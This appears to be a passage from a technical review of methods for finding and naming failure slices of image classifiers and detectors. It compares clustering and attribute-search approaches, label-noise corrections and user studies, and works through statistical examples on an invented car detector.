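### The embedding decides what can form a cluster

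Images can form a cluster only if the embedding places them close together, so the choice of embedding affects which failures a method can find. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that clusters are often hard to interpret because the embedding mixes several features together. It attributes the poor coherence of many slices found by clustering to this mixing.

Liu and colleagues showed this by changing only the embedding in their method. They planted three weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average share of the ten highest-ranked images that had the planted attribute. The last row gives the share among all misclassified images, without clustering.

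| Embedding built from | Medical devices (tied to the class) | Side view (rare in training) | Frontal view (wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report text only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| No clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata alone worked best for the side view because they record the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They also record the frontal view, but for that view they did much worse than no clustering, and more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. The researchers attribute this to the small number of affected images and the many other errors that the wrong labels caused. An embedding that contains the relevant attribute therefore helps a great deal, but the failures must also stand out from the other errors.

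CLIP learned its embedding from images paired with text, so the embedding is likely to separate images that people would caption differently. Captions often mention snow or a dog, but rarely a faint compression pattern. Failures caused by such a pattern could lie close together in the detector's own embedding but be scattered across CLIP's. If the engineers switched to CLIP, Group B might disappear and some of Group C might form a cluster.

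Despite this bias, the embedding can evidently register more than the main object. When Alblas and colleagues added artificial rain, snow, blur and black bars to their dog photographs, the clusters followed these defects even when they were mild. But to bring out the surroundings, the researchers had to subtract the average embedding of each breed. The photographs were grouped strongly by breed before this step, and the breeds were mixed afterwards. The subtraction changed which clusters existed, although the classifier and its errors stayed the same.

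The evidence for image-text embeddings is also less clear than it looks. Stanford AI Lab reports that they beat embeddings based on a single type of data by at least nine percentage points, and the classifier's own internal values by 15. It scored each embedding on how well it recovered slices defined by human annotations, which gives an advantage to embeddings shaped by human language. The classifier's internal values might do better on weaknesses that people have no word for, but the test included none.

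The study of 99 variants suggests that this matters. Heatmaps did poorly on planted defects such as blur, which affect the whole image, because two blurred faces with shadows in different places can produce quite different heatmaps. On failures that the networks had before anyone planted a defect, a variant with HUDD's heatmaps had the highest purity, 92% compared with 87% for the recommended variant. But it covered 91% of the causes, while the recommended variant covered 100%.

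### Why planted slices cannot test for opaque ones

To know whether a method has missed a slice, researchers need to know which slices exist, so in practice they plant some. They choose an attribute, make the model fail on it, and check whether the method finds that slice. Every slice planted this way has a name, because the researchers needed the name to plant it.

Several studies also remove the other failures from the scoring, or from the data altogether:

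- Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated some of their classifiers and scattered all errors outside the planted slice at random, so that there would probably be no other coherent slice to find.
- Attaoui and colleagues left out any cluster that contained no image with a planted defect. For the networks' existing failures, they used only images whose failure they could link to a known simulator setting, such as a gaze close to the border between two directions. They note that they couldn't do this for every image, for example when a shadow changed the apparent shape of a nose.
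- *GH-ESD* comes with a benchmark for which three researchers studied the errors of several detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 types of failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these types. The team then replaced the model's output with the correct answer wherever an error matched none of them.

These choices make sense for a fair comparison of methods. Otherwise, if a method returned a real weakness that nobody had planted, the score would wrongly count it as a mistake. But the failures the researchers removed are the ones most likely to be opaque, and the score of 96.7% covers only what remains.

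In the two experiments on dog photographs, the method of Alblas and colleagues assigned all the photographs to clusters when every image had artificial defects, and 47% of them when no defects were added. Strong artificial defects give the images a common feature that ordinary failures may lack.

The missing information leaves a wide range of possible results. Suppose 70% of a detector's failure regions are describable and a method finds 36% of those. It then finds between 25% and 55% of all regions, depending on how many of the opaque ones it finds. The benchmark cannot narrow this range, and engineers don't know the true share of describable regions either.

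*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* criticises benchmarks with predefined slices for similar reasons, and its measure of compactness doesn't require slices to have names. The paper's evidence for the measure, however, is that it ranks methods in nearly the same order as the benchmark with named slices, and that it rises as portraits are narrowed down by hair colour and sex. These checks support using the measure on slices that people can describe, but they can't show that a compact slice without a name is a real weakness.

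Researchers could plant weaknesses that have no name by making a simulated classifier fail around random points in an embedding. A method that clusters in the same embedding would find these weaknesses easily, but a method that uses a different embedding might be unable to find them. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with errors planted in several embeddings.

### Using clusters that have no name

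The usual reply is that a cluster can be useful without a name. HUDD selects new training images by their resemblance to existing clusters, so the engineers who label them don't need to know what the images have in common. *GH-ESD* reports a similar experiment, in which the researchers scored each image by its similarity to the slices that a method had found, then retrained the last part of a classifier on high- and low-scoring images, without using the slices' descriptions. With Domino's slices, accuracy on the worst group was 89.8% for a set of bird photographs and 82.7% for CelebA portraits. With *GH-ESD*'s own slices, it was 90.4% and 88.2%.

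The result suggests that engineers can retrain a model with slices they haven't named, but the comparison includes no unrepaired classifier, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Retraining with slices from a third method, FACTS, reached only 60% on the portraits. The worst groups again had names, such as water birds photographed on land.

Naming a group of failures makes it easier to collect more examples of them. *GH-ESD* searched a different dataset for images matching the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Giving these images extra weight in training raised the detector's average precision on bicycles to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all bicycle images. Gupta and colleagues used named failure types to decide where an indoor robot should gather more examples, such as near featureless walls. The robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18% with these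 examples, but only to 34% with the same number from random places. An engineer with an unnamed cluster can still search existing images by similarity, but cannot tell a driver or a robot operator where to collect new ones.

Names also matter for the safety analysis. Attaoui and colleagues explain that engineers have to judge how likely and how dangerous each failure scenario is, and what to do about it. A bag on a child seat is common but leads only to a false alarm. A misread gaze could stop the car from noticing that the driver is looking away. Engineers can count how often an unnamed cluster occurs in their test data, but they can't say whether it will be more common in another city or in winter.

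An unnamed cluster could be very valuable for monitoring. Suppose Group B's neighbourhood holds 1,000 frames. A monitor that rejects all of them would prevent 600 misses and discard 400 correct detections, or about 0.7 for each miss prevented, compared with about ten for the readable Group A rule. If the neighbourhood holds 30,000 frames, the monitor would discard 49 correct detections for each miss prevented, and the engineers would have no reason to use it.

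The results of Gupta and colleagues support monitoring with named failure types. They gave a vision-language model their list of categories and asked it to warn of crashes in dashcam videos. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.4% with the list and 54.1% without it. This monitor receives its categories as text, so the experiment doesn't test unnamed clusters.

A monitor also cannot use Domino's groups directly, because Domino assigns an image to a group partly by its true label, which engineers have for test images but a car on the road does not. The engineers would have to redraw the group's boundary using only the embedding, then recount, on new images, the misses and correct detections that fall inside it.

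## Starting from human attributes and searching for weak spots

Engineers can also work in the opposite order, first labeling every image with a fixed list of attributes and then searching for combinations on which the model makes many errors. Any weak spot they find already has a description, because the attributes define it. The search also counts the images the model got right, so it would not return "urban, daytime, parked cars", the phrase for Group B that had a lift below 1.

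### Labelling images and ranking combinations

Few image datasets record attributes such as clothing colour or blur, and paying people to add them is slow and expensive. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore used CLIP as the labeller. For driving scenes, they cut out each pedestrian and had CLIP choose between terms such as "young" and "adult". They based the terms on a published scheme for describing pedestrians in an operational design domain. A search algorithm called SliceLine then went through all single attributes and all pairs, and gave each slice S a score:

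score(S) = 0.95 · (e_S − e) / e − 0.05 · (n − |S|) / |S|

Here e_S is the error rate in the slice, e the average error rate, n the number of images and |S| the number in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. Group A would score 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.88. The search skips any slice with less than 1% of the images.

### How wrong labels hide a rare slice

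A labeller that makes a few mistakes can hide a serious weakness if the attribute is rare. A second invented test has 100,000 frames, again with one car each and 2,000 misses. The detector misses 400 of the 1,000 cars near roadworks, and 900 of the 10,000 cars in dark, low-contrast frames. The labeller is right 90% of the time, whether or not the attribute is present.

It correctly marks 900 of the 1,000 roadworks frames, but it also wrongly marks 10% of the other 99,000, which adds 9,900. The slice has 10,800 frames, and only one in twelve shows roadworks. The slice's errors are 360 misses from real roadworks frames and 160 from other frames, so the measured error rate is 520 / 10,800, or 4.8%, when the true rate for roadworks is 40%.

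| | Roadworks | Night, low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that fit | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True error rate | 40% | 9% |
| Frames the labeller marks | 10,800 | 18,000 |
| Share of marked frames that fit | 8.3% | 50% |
| Measured error rate | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Score with correct labels | 13.10 | 2.88 |
| Score with the labeller's labels | 0.92 | 1.25 |

With correct labels, roadworks would be by far the worst slice. With the labeller's labels, it ranks below the night slice.

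Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let p be the share of marked images that really have the attribute, and q the share of unmarked images that really lack it. If m is the measured error rate among marked images and m′ the rate among unmarked ones, the estimated true rate is

[m · q − m′ · (1 − p)] / (p + q − 1)

For roadworks, p is 0.083, q is 0.999, m is 4.8% and m′ is 1.7%, and the formula returns the true 40%. But the engineers have to estimate p by checking a sample of labels by hand, and Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 per attribute. On average, about five of 60 roadworks labels would be correct. If the engineers found three correct labels, the formula would give 66%, and if they found seven, it would give 29%.

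The formula also assumes that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the model's. This can easily be false, since a half-hidden pedestrian is hard for both. Suppose the detector misses the car in every one of the 100 roadworks frames that the labeller overlooks. The total number of misses near roadworks is still 400, but the corrected estimate falls to 32.5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption did not always hold in their experiments, but they used it because measuring the dependence would take extensive human effort.

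Their portrait experiment tests the correction against the CelebA dataset's own labels. CLIP marked 7,393 portraits as women in hats, but the dataset lists only 2,947. For this group, the measured error rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, raising the measured rate from 33% to 69% when the true rate was 51%. The researchers argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it.

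The correction also removed a misleading result. Without it, the top-ranked slice was people with hats and pale skin, an attribute CLIP labels badly. The method discards slices where p + q is close to 1, because the labels then carry almost no information and the formula divides by almost zero.

### Weak spots in public driving and rail models

Gannamaneni and colleagues then searched for pedestrians that three road and rail models missed. They excluded small pedestrians from the search, partly because their labels were unreliable and partly because size would have dominated the results.

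| Dataset | Average error rate | Worst of the top five slices | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (driving) | 5.7% | Partly hidden, not blurry | 22% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 (rail) | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

A safety engineer can act on these descriptions, but some of the labels behind them are poor. All five top slices for BDD100K include "not blurry", and CLIP was right on only 48% of the pedestrians it labelled that way. It was right on 71% of those it labelled "blurry", so the formula divides the measured difference between sharp and blurry pedestrians by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which makes it about five times larger. It would also be odd for a detector to do worse on sharp images. The "partly hidden" label is more trustworthy because it comes from the dataset's own annotations.

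The rail model's 100% error rate needs similar caution. The researchers list this slice as 46 percentage points worse than average, which would make its error rate 110%, so the formula apparently produced an impossible value that they then capped. CLIP was right on 42% of the people it labelled "young" in this dataset and 56% of those it labelled as having dark skin. The rail model may well have trouble with such pedestrians, but these labels are too unreliable to show how much.

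### Larger vocabularies and thousands of slices

A longer list of attributes can describe more failures. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had a GPT model write the list. They asked it for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and for features that would make the task hard. They also showed it pairs of images and asked what distinguished them. For a van, the resulting labels included its shape and colour, whether it was damaged, and how cluttered the background was.

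The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, so Chen and colleagues used a search that avoids checking them all. It starts with single attributes and adds one at a time. If fewer than ten images show a red car at night, adding more attributes can't raise that number, so the search drops the whole branch. It can't drop a branch for having a low error rate, because a model may do well on cars at night but badly on red cars at night. The search ran about 115 times faster than checking every combination of three attributes, and about 510 times faster for four.

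Chen and colleagues count a slice as an error slice if the model's score there is at least 0.2 below its overall score. With three attributes per slice, they found 1,086 error slices for a classifier of five kinds of bear. In one of them, the classifier appears to confuse white teddy bears with polar bears. They found between 2,014 and 4,808 slices for each of four detectors of cars and pedestrians. On average, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% between detectors, but only by 31% between three bear classifiers. The detectors may therefore share weaknesses that come from the task itself, although they were also tested on the same images.

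Some of these slices could be due to chance. The bear classifier was right on 78% of images in a later test, so a slice of ten images with no special difficulty has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 20 points lower, and the search examines very many slices. Chen and colleagues also argue that a few wrong labels hardly change a slice's average. This is true for common attributes, but in the roadworks example, a labeller with 90% accuracy lowers the measured error rate from 40% to 4.8%, far short of their threshold.

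The slices are still useful for repairing a model. When Chen and colleagues added 500 training images that matched the worst slices, a detector's average precision rose from 0.651 to 0.683. Adding 500 random images raised it only to 0.655.

*GH-ESD* replaces lists of attributes with sentences about single objects. "Bicycle partially occluded by a person" specifies which object is hidden, while the labels "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" could also describe a person hidden behind a bicycle. A language model writes these sentences as hypotheses, some from general knowledge and some from descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model then rates from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each hypothesis. For each hypothesis, the method sorts the objects by rating and keeps the hypothesis if the error rises steeply enough with the rating in at least one stretch of the list.

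This test rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and it kept "dumpsters that look like trucks". A steep rise in one part of the list is weaker evidence than a steady rise over the whole list, because the method can pick the steepest of many parts. The researchers therefore also tried a rank correlation, corrected for testing many hypotheses, and got nearly the same results.

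On the *GH-ESD* benchmark, the method produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched one of the benchmark's failure types. Together they covered 90% of the types. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the types. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of what counted as a match. Rating single objects instead of whole images also helped. For faces partly hidden by objects, it raised the number of correct cases among the ten highest-rated from six to eight.

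### Concepts inside the model

The labels in all these methods come from a second model, so a description may have little to do with how the tested model reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* avoids this by working only with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict human concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then compute their answers from those predictions alone.

The method changes the predicted concepts one at a time and keeps those that most affect the answer. It then clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for these concepts, which groups images with similar concept errors. Finally, it names each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership, so the names come from a fixed vocabulary.

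Researchers already knew that models rely too much on the background when classifying land and water birds pasted onto different backgrounds. *CB-SLICE* found a more specific problem in one cluster, where the model wrongly predicted "medium size" for land birds and then classified them as water birds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The background alone does not explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

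The method can also distinguish clusters of failures where the model gets a concept wrong from those where it gets the important concepts right but they rarely appeared together in its training data. Engineers might fix the first kind with clearer examples of the concept and the second with more examples of the combination.

In tests with known weaknesses, about 83% of the ten bird images that *CB-SLICE* ranked highest belonged to the right group, compared with 62% for Domino on the same model. But *CB-SLICE* needs complete and correct concept labels for training, and it cannot be applied to an ordinary car detector. Its descriptions can also miss the cause of an error. For example, if a faint image pattern makes the model misjudge size, the method reports the size error but not the pattern. A monitor on the road couldn't check a rule such as "the model got the size wrong" because it would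 need to know the true size.

### Combinations that the test set lacks

A search through existing images cannot measure how a model performs on a combination of attributes that hardly ever appears in them. Chen and colleagues tried to predict weak spots of this kind by replacing one term in a known error slice with a similar one. On the slices predicted this way, a car and pedestrian detector scored 64.6% lower than it did overall. When a GPT model proposed slices without knowing the detector's errors, the drop was 18%. For the bear classifier, the drop was 7.6% on slices predicted by replacing a term and 18.4% on slices proposed by GPT.

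*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) generates the missing images. A language-model agent picks one keyword from each of several categories, a tool turns the keywords into a test image, and the tested model passes or fails. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results to estimate where failures are likely and how uncertain each estimate is. In some steps, it overrides the agent and chooses the next test.

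Martin and colleagues first trained classifiers on handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations of digit and colour. They left either one digit, one colour, or ten random combinations out of the training data. The agent found the failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing, because those gaps formed a pattern it could recognise and the random ones did not.

They then tested an airborne system that detects other aircraft. Five categories (time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather) gave 1,440 combinations. An image generator drew the scenes, and the researchers added aircraft movements from real recordings. The search found many more failures when the statistical model could override the agent than when the agent only consulted it, partly because the agent sometimes repeated tests. The paper graphs these results but doesn't give a total number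 of failures.

Some failures in such a test don't matter on a real flight. The 1,440 combinations include heavy rain from a clear sky, and a detector may fail on a generated image because of how the generator drew it. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose to test on existing images partly to avoid this second problem. The keyword list also limits the search. Martin and colleagues plan to let the agent use an open vocabulary, so that an expert no longer has to define the input space.

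### What an empty result means

Searching over human attributes makes the results readable, but the search cannot find a failure that is unrelated to those attributes. Suppose a faint compression pattern appears in 1,000 of 100,000 frames, regardless of weather, time of day or type of car, and the detector misses half the cars in these frames. In every slice that the attributes can define, about 1% of the frames have the pattern, so the slice's error rate is no higher than average. The search therefore returns nothing, although the pattern accounts for 500 misses.

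A search that finds no weak spots does not show that the detector has none, though an engineer could easily read it that way. With the settings used by Gannamaneni and colleagues, an empty result means only that no single attribute or pair of attributes covering at least 1% of the images had an estimated error rate that reached 1.5 times the average. The evidence is even weaker for small slices. If a detector misses none of the cars in a slice of ten frames, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit.

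*GH-ESD* concedes that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering methods could find weaknesses outside their chosen dimensions. They also limited their search to missed objects. To describe false alarms, they would have needed terms for nearly everything that a detector could mistake for a pedestrian.

It would help to know what share of all errors the discovered slices cover, but none of the five papers gives this figure among its main results:

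- Gannamaneni and colleagues report it for the top slices of competing methods, such as 64% for Domino, but not for their own. Their published counts imply about 38% for "hat, not bald". Their other six top slices also consist of people in hats, so they probably add little.
- Chen and colleagues report how many slices they found, but the slices overlap, so the number says little about coverage.
- *GH-ESD* reports coverage only of its benchmark's failure types, not of all errors.
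- *CB-SLICE* assigns every misclassified image to a cluster, so its coverage is complete by design, whether or not the descriptions are any good.
- Martin and colleagues track how many failing keyword combinations they find, which is different from the share of errors in real operation.

As with recall, high coverage would mean little if the slices also contained most of the images.

### Both strategies on the invented car detector

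The two strategies would give different results for the original car detector and its 2,000 misses.

| | Clustering first | Attributes first |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (900 misses, "night, low contrast") | Finds it if the embedding separates dark frames, but still has to name it | Finds it along with its name and lift, if the vocabulary has both terms |
| Group B (600 misses, close together, no obvious name) | Finds the cluster but may give it a misleading name | Finds nothing |
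| Group C (500 scattered misses) | Treats most as noise or spreads them over other clusters | Finds only regions that have a description and enough frames |

The attribute search does better on Group A, and it can also find failures that share an attribute but lie far apart in the embedding, which may include some of Group C. If a small region has a description but only a few frames, engineers can collect or generate more images that fit the description, as Martin and colleagues do.

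The engineers need clustering for Group B. The attribute search finds only one weak spot, "night, low contrast", and 1,100 of the 2,000 misses lie outside it. Of those 1,100, 600 may belong to a region where the detector misses more than half the cars. A certifier who read a report based only on the attribute search might conclude that the detector is reliable everywhere outside that one weak spot.

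The engineers can use both strategies. They first run the attribute search and set aside the misses it accounts for, then cluster the remaining misses in the detector's embedding. If Group B turns out to be a real failure region, they can look for a term missing from their vocabulary, or tell the certifier that the region exists but they cannot describe it.

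## Testing whether a cluster's description is true

If the engineers look at Group B for long enough, one of them will suggest a name for it. A vision-language model will suggest a name for any set of pictures. The model that Alblas and colleagues used even described the dog photographs that belonged to no cluster, as "side-facing, outdoor, low-angle, occluded, cluttered-background". That description is much like the ones it produced for the real clusters.

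A useful description has to fit the pictures in the cluster, which anyone can check by looking. The model must also do badly on other pictures that fit the description, and the cluster can't show whether it does. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. Discovery methods look for errors, so one may return only the 10% that the model got wrong. An engineer who sees only these errors may conclude that the model always fails on such scenes.

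### What happened when people named the clusters

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people make this mistake. They trained a model to report which objects appear in everyday photographs. They call it an object detection model, although it draws no boxes. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, a method that clusters a two-dimensional map of the model's own embedding. They added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline for these 40 slices.

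Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 of the sets, without knowing which method had produced them. Each set appeared as 20 photographs with the errors outlined in red. The students described a group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the photographs that fit, and rated how hard the set was to describe. Three students saw each set, which gave 180 descriptions.

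To score a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of the object by how well they matched the text, then checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that fit. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs that best matched a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". The researchers scored only the 136 of 180 descriptions for which they found at least 15 fitting photographs, so the study provides little evidence about descriptions of rare situations.

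The table gives the share of correct descriptions under this scoring and under two alternatives. Both alternatives compare the fitting photographs with all test photographs of the object, and the second also finds the fitting ones with a different search.

| Source of the 20 photographs | Photographs that fit the description | Correct (main scoring) | Correct (compared with all photographs) | Correct (different search) |
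|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |

Under the main scoring, 51% of descriptions were correct. Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's 14-point lead over random errors is not statistically significant, since the standard error of the difference is about ten points. The three sources ranked in the same order under every scoring, but the overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68%. None of these percentages is therefore a reliable estimate of how often people are right.

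The students found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. But descriptions that fit more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct, as the zebra example would lead us to expect. Among descriptions of the algorithms' slices, 60% of those that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% overall.

The students also disagreed with one another. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Some slices seemed to contain more than one group, and in a pilot study people wrote descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The researchers then asked for a single group, which forced people to leave something out. Several students wanted to see photographs from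 outside the slice, and one wanted to use them to check how good the description was.

This is an early result from one model, five kinds of everyday object and 15 students. The researchers also drew the scoring photographs from the test set that the algorithms had already searched, and a stricter test would use new ones. Two user studies from 2025 involved practitioners but mostly measured their opinions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, all four practitioners preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor on every criterion. Six driver-assistance experts tried *VISLIX* and mostly praised it, though two found its explanations superficial.

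One of these six experts suspected that snow hurt the car detector's performance. He searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted the search until it returned eight missed cars and five false alarms. The tool gave a recall of 0.27, meaning that the detector had found 27% of the cars, and the expert concluded that snow cover and low visibility can hurt the detector. But the search covers only errors, and the tool adds correctly detected cars only if they lie close to those errors in the embedding. Here it can have added only three, making 11 cars in total. The expert may well be right about snow, but the recall on these 11 cars is poor evidence for it.

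### Planted blind spots

Plumb and colleagues instead tested how many of a model's weaknesses the discovery methods find. They generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained 100 models to report whether an image contained a square. They deliberately mislabelled training images that had certain combinations of features. This gave each model one to three blind spots in which it was almost always wrong, while it was right about 99% of the time everywhere else.

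PlaneSpot, which they introduced in the same paper, found 88% of the blind spots, Spotlight 79%, Domino 64% and a fourth method, Barlow, 43%. Only 2% to 9% of the groups the methods returned matched no blind spot. The researchers then planted blind spots in models trained on real photographs. Even with relaxed criteria for finding one, PlaneSpot found only 48%, Domino 38%, Spotlight 14% and Barlow 9%. They could not calculate the share of false groups in this test, because a model trained on real photographs probably has other weaknesses that nobody planted.

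The methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. A person who writes one description for such a group can get at most half of it right. Real weaknesses can also be much milder than these planted ones. For example, the invented car detector still finds 91% of the cars in Group A's frames.

PlaneSpot found more planted blind spots than Domino in both experiments, but the students in the later study wrote more correct descriptions with Domino. The difference in that study narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. Still, scoring a method on planted blind spots does not replace testing the descriptions that people write with its help.

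### A test with new images

The engineers can test a description as follows:

1. They write it down, with rules for applying it, before they see any new results. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.
2. They collect new images that fit. The people who decide which images fit must not see the detector's output.
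3. For each of these images, they find one that does not fit but is otherwise similar, for example with a car of the same size at the same distance.
4. They compare the error rates in the two groups.
5. They give the same describer random sets of images, mixed in among the real clusters, and test those descriptions in the same way.

Step 4 needs enough images to tell a real difference from chance. If the true error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of images needed in each group is roughly

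n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the detector misses 9% of the cars in dark, low-contrast frames and 2% in matched frames. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1015 / 0.0049, or about 163 images per group. It slightly underestimates the number needed when one group has only three or four misses. A standard correction raises the number to about 193, so the engineers collect 200 images for each group.

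They should see about 18 misses in the dark frames and four in the matched ones. If the two miss rates were equal, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time. The test confirms that the detector is weaker in such frames, but it measures the miss rate only roughly, since 18 misses in 200 are consistent with a rate from about 6% to 14%.

The phrase for Group B, "urban, daytime, parked cars", would fail the same test. The engineers would expect about four misses in each group, and this result would rule out a difference of more than about three percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more images, about 3,800 per group to tell a 3% miss rate from a 2% one.

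The matched images make the test stricter than a monitor requires, because a description can fail it by naming something that only occurs alongside the real cause, yet still be useful for monitoring. The engineers should therefore also compare the images that fit the description with an ordinary random sample.

The way engineers search for images can bias the result too. Johnson and colleagues tried two ways of searching with CLIP on five descriptions. On the photographs that fit the descriptions, the tested model's accuracy was 47% with one method and 30% with the other. One reason may be that CLIP ranks clear, typical views highest. The tested model recognised 88% of the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Taking every fitting frame from a new stretch of driving is safer, if there are enough of them.

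### What random sets reveal

In the study by Johnson and colleagues, 35% of the descriptions of random errors were correct under the main scoring. Small samples explain little of this. If a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of photograph, a sample of 15 will make its accuracy look at least 20 points lower only about 6% of the time. More likely, random errors include whatever kinds of error are common. Group A makes up 45% of the invented detector's misses, so 20 random misses will include about nine dark, low-contrast frames. Someone who looks at them may write "night" and be correct even though no clustering was done.

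Random sets of errors show whether the clustering helped. To find out how often an invented description passes the test, the engineers should draw random sets from all frames, of which the detector got 98% right. A description of such a set can pass only by luck, or because the describer guessed a real weakness without evidence from the pictures. If the engineers test 40 descriptions unrelated to the detector's errors, about one will appear to mark a weak spot at the 5% level. They can use fresh images to retest the descriptions that pass.

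### Generated images as test cases

New images can be hard to get. About one frame in ten is dark and low in contrast, so the engineers need about 2,000 new frames to get 200 like this. If roadworks appear in one frame in a hundred, they need 20,000 to get 200 that show roadworks.

They could edit existing images instead. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator that follows the outlines of a real photograph but changes chosen attributes, such as hair colour. A vision-language model then checks that the new attribute is present and that the original label still applies. About 70–80% of the images pass. Generating 1,000 images takes about an hour, and checking them takes ten minutes. Xu and colleagues use the images to retrain models, but an original and its edited copy would also make a closely matched pair for step 3.

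Such a pair is useful only if nothing else has changed. Xu and colleagues note that standard generators often draw a darker-skinned man with black hair when asked for a darker-skinned woman with red hair. The checks also make mistakes. They were more than 90% accurate for most attributes, including hair colour and skin tone, but one of the two checking models was only about 80% accurate for emotions.

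Generated images can make a false description look true, because the generator leaves traces in every image that can cause misses themselves. Suppose the engineers turn 1,000 daytime frames into night scenes, and the detector's misses rise from 20 to 90. They then run the original frames through the generator without asking for night, and the detector misses 80. The generator's traces therefore account for 60 of the 70 added misses, and darkness for only ten.

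Conversely, if the generated night scenes lack the noise and glare of real camera images, the detector may do well on them and fail on the road. The automatic check can hide more failures by rejecting images in which the car is hard to see. If it rejects 250 of the 1,000 night scenes, including 60 of the 90 misses, the measured miss rate falls from 9% to 4%.

A simulator avoids part of the problem because it can render the same street by day and by night with every car in the same place. The engineers then know the correct answers without needing a vision-language model to check them. But rendered images also differ from camera images. With either source, the engineers should first compare error rates on real and artificial images for a condition where they have plenty of real images, such as rain. They should treat the artificial images as a way to choose which real ones to collect.

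Xu and colleagues give some evidence that results from edited images carry over to real ones. After they added edited images with pink objects and fabric textures to the training data, a classifier's accuracy on real photographs of pink objects rose from 69.9% to 74.8%. However, these percentages fit a sample of 103 photographs, which would mean the classifier got only five more right.

### Can automatic describers do better than people?

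Alblas and colleagues checked by hand whether the leading words of their automatic descriptions fit the dog photographs, and found that they fit 79% to 100% of the images in each cluster checked. The leading words therefore described these clusters well, but the check doesn't show whether the classifier fails on other photographs that match the description. It also covered only the leading words. When the researchers added artificial defects to the photographs, one description correctly mentioned blur but ended with "indoor", which did not consistently apply.

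Explaining an error is harder than describing a picture. In *VISLIX*, one model answered questions about each error and another turned the answers into an explanation. One of the tool's explanations was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely the detector had found only part of a dog lying among them. Another attributed a group of chair errors to confusion with objects such as "wigs", although the main difficulty was probably that the detections were tiny. Giving the model their size didn't help. The tool used LLaVA and GPT-3.5, which are now old, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

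The descriptions did contain useful information. When the researchers used them to pick images for one more round of training a person detector, its average precision rose from 0.754 to 0.785, about the same as when they picked images by embedding (0.788). A further round on the original training data lowered it to 0.727.

None of these studies had people and a vision-language model describe the same clusters and then tested both sets of descriptions on new images, so they can't show whose descriptions are more accurate. The 73% that students reached with Domino's slices can't be compared with the 79–100% for dog photographs, because the first figure is about the model's errors and the second is about the content of the pictures.

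An automatic describer can still suggest many candidates with little effort, provided that someone else decides which new images fit them. Otherwise, the same mistake can affect both steps. For example, the describer might call blurred frames "foggy" and then label new blurred frames the same way. The detector would probably do badly on those frames too, so the description would pass although fog had nothing to do with the errors. *GH-ESD* tries to guard against false matches by ignoring weak ones and requiring errors to rise with the strength of the match. This removes matches that are unrelated to the errors, but errors would also rise with "fogginess" if the describer's rating measured blur. A person has to check the new images for fog to catch this mistake.

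## Why some failure regions resist description

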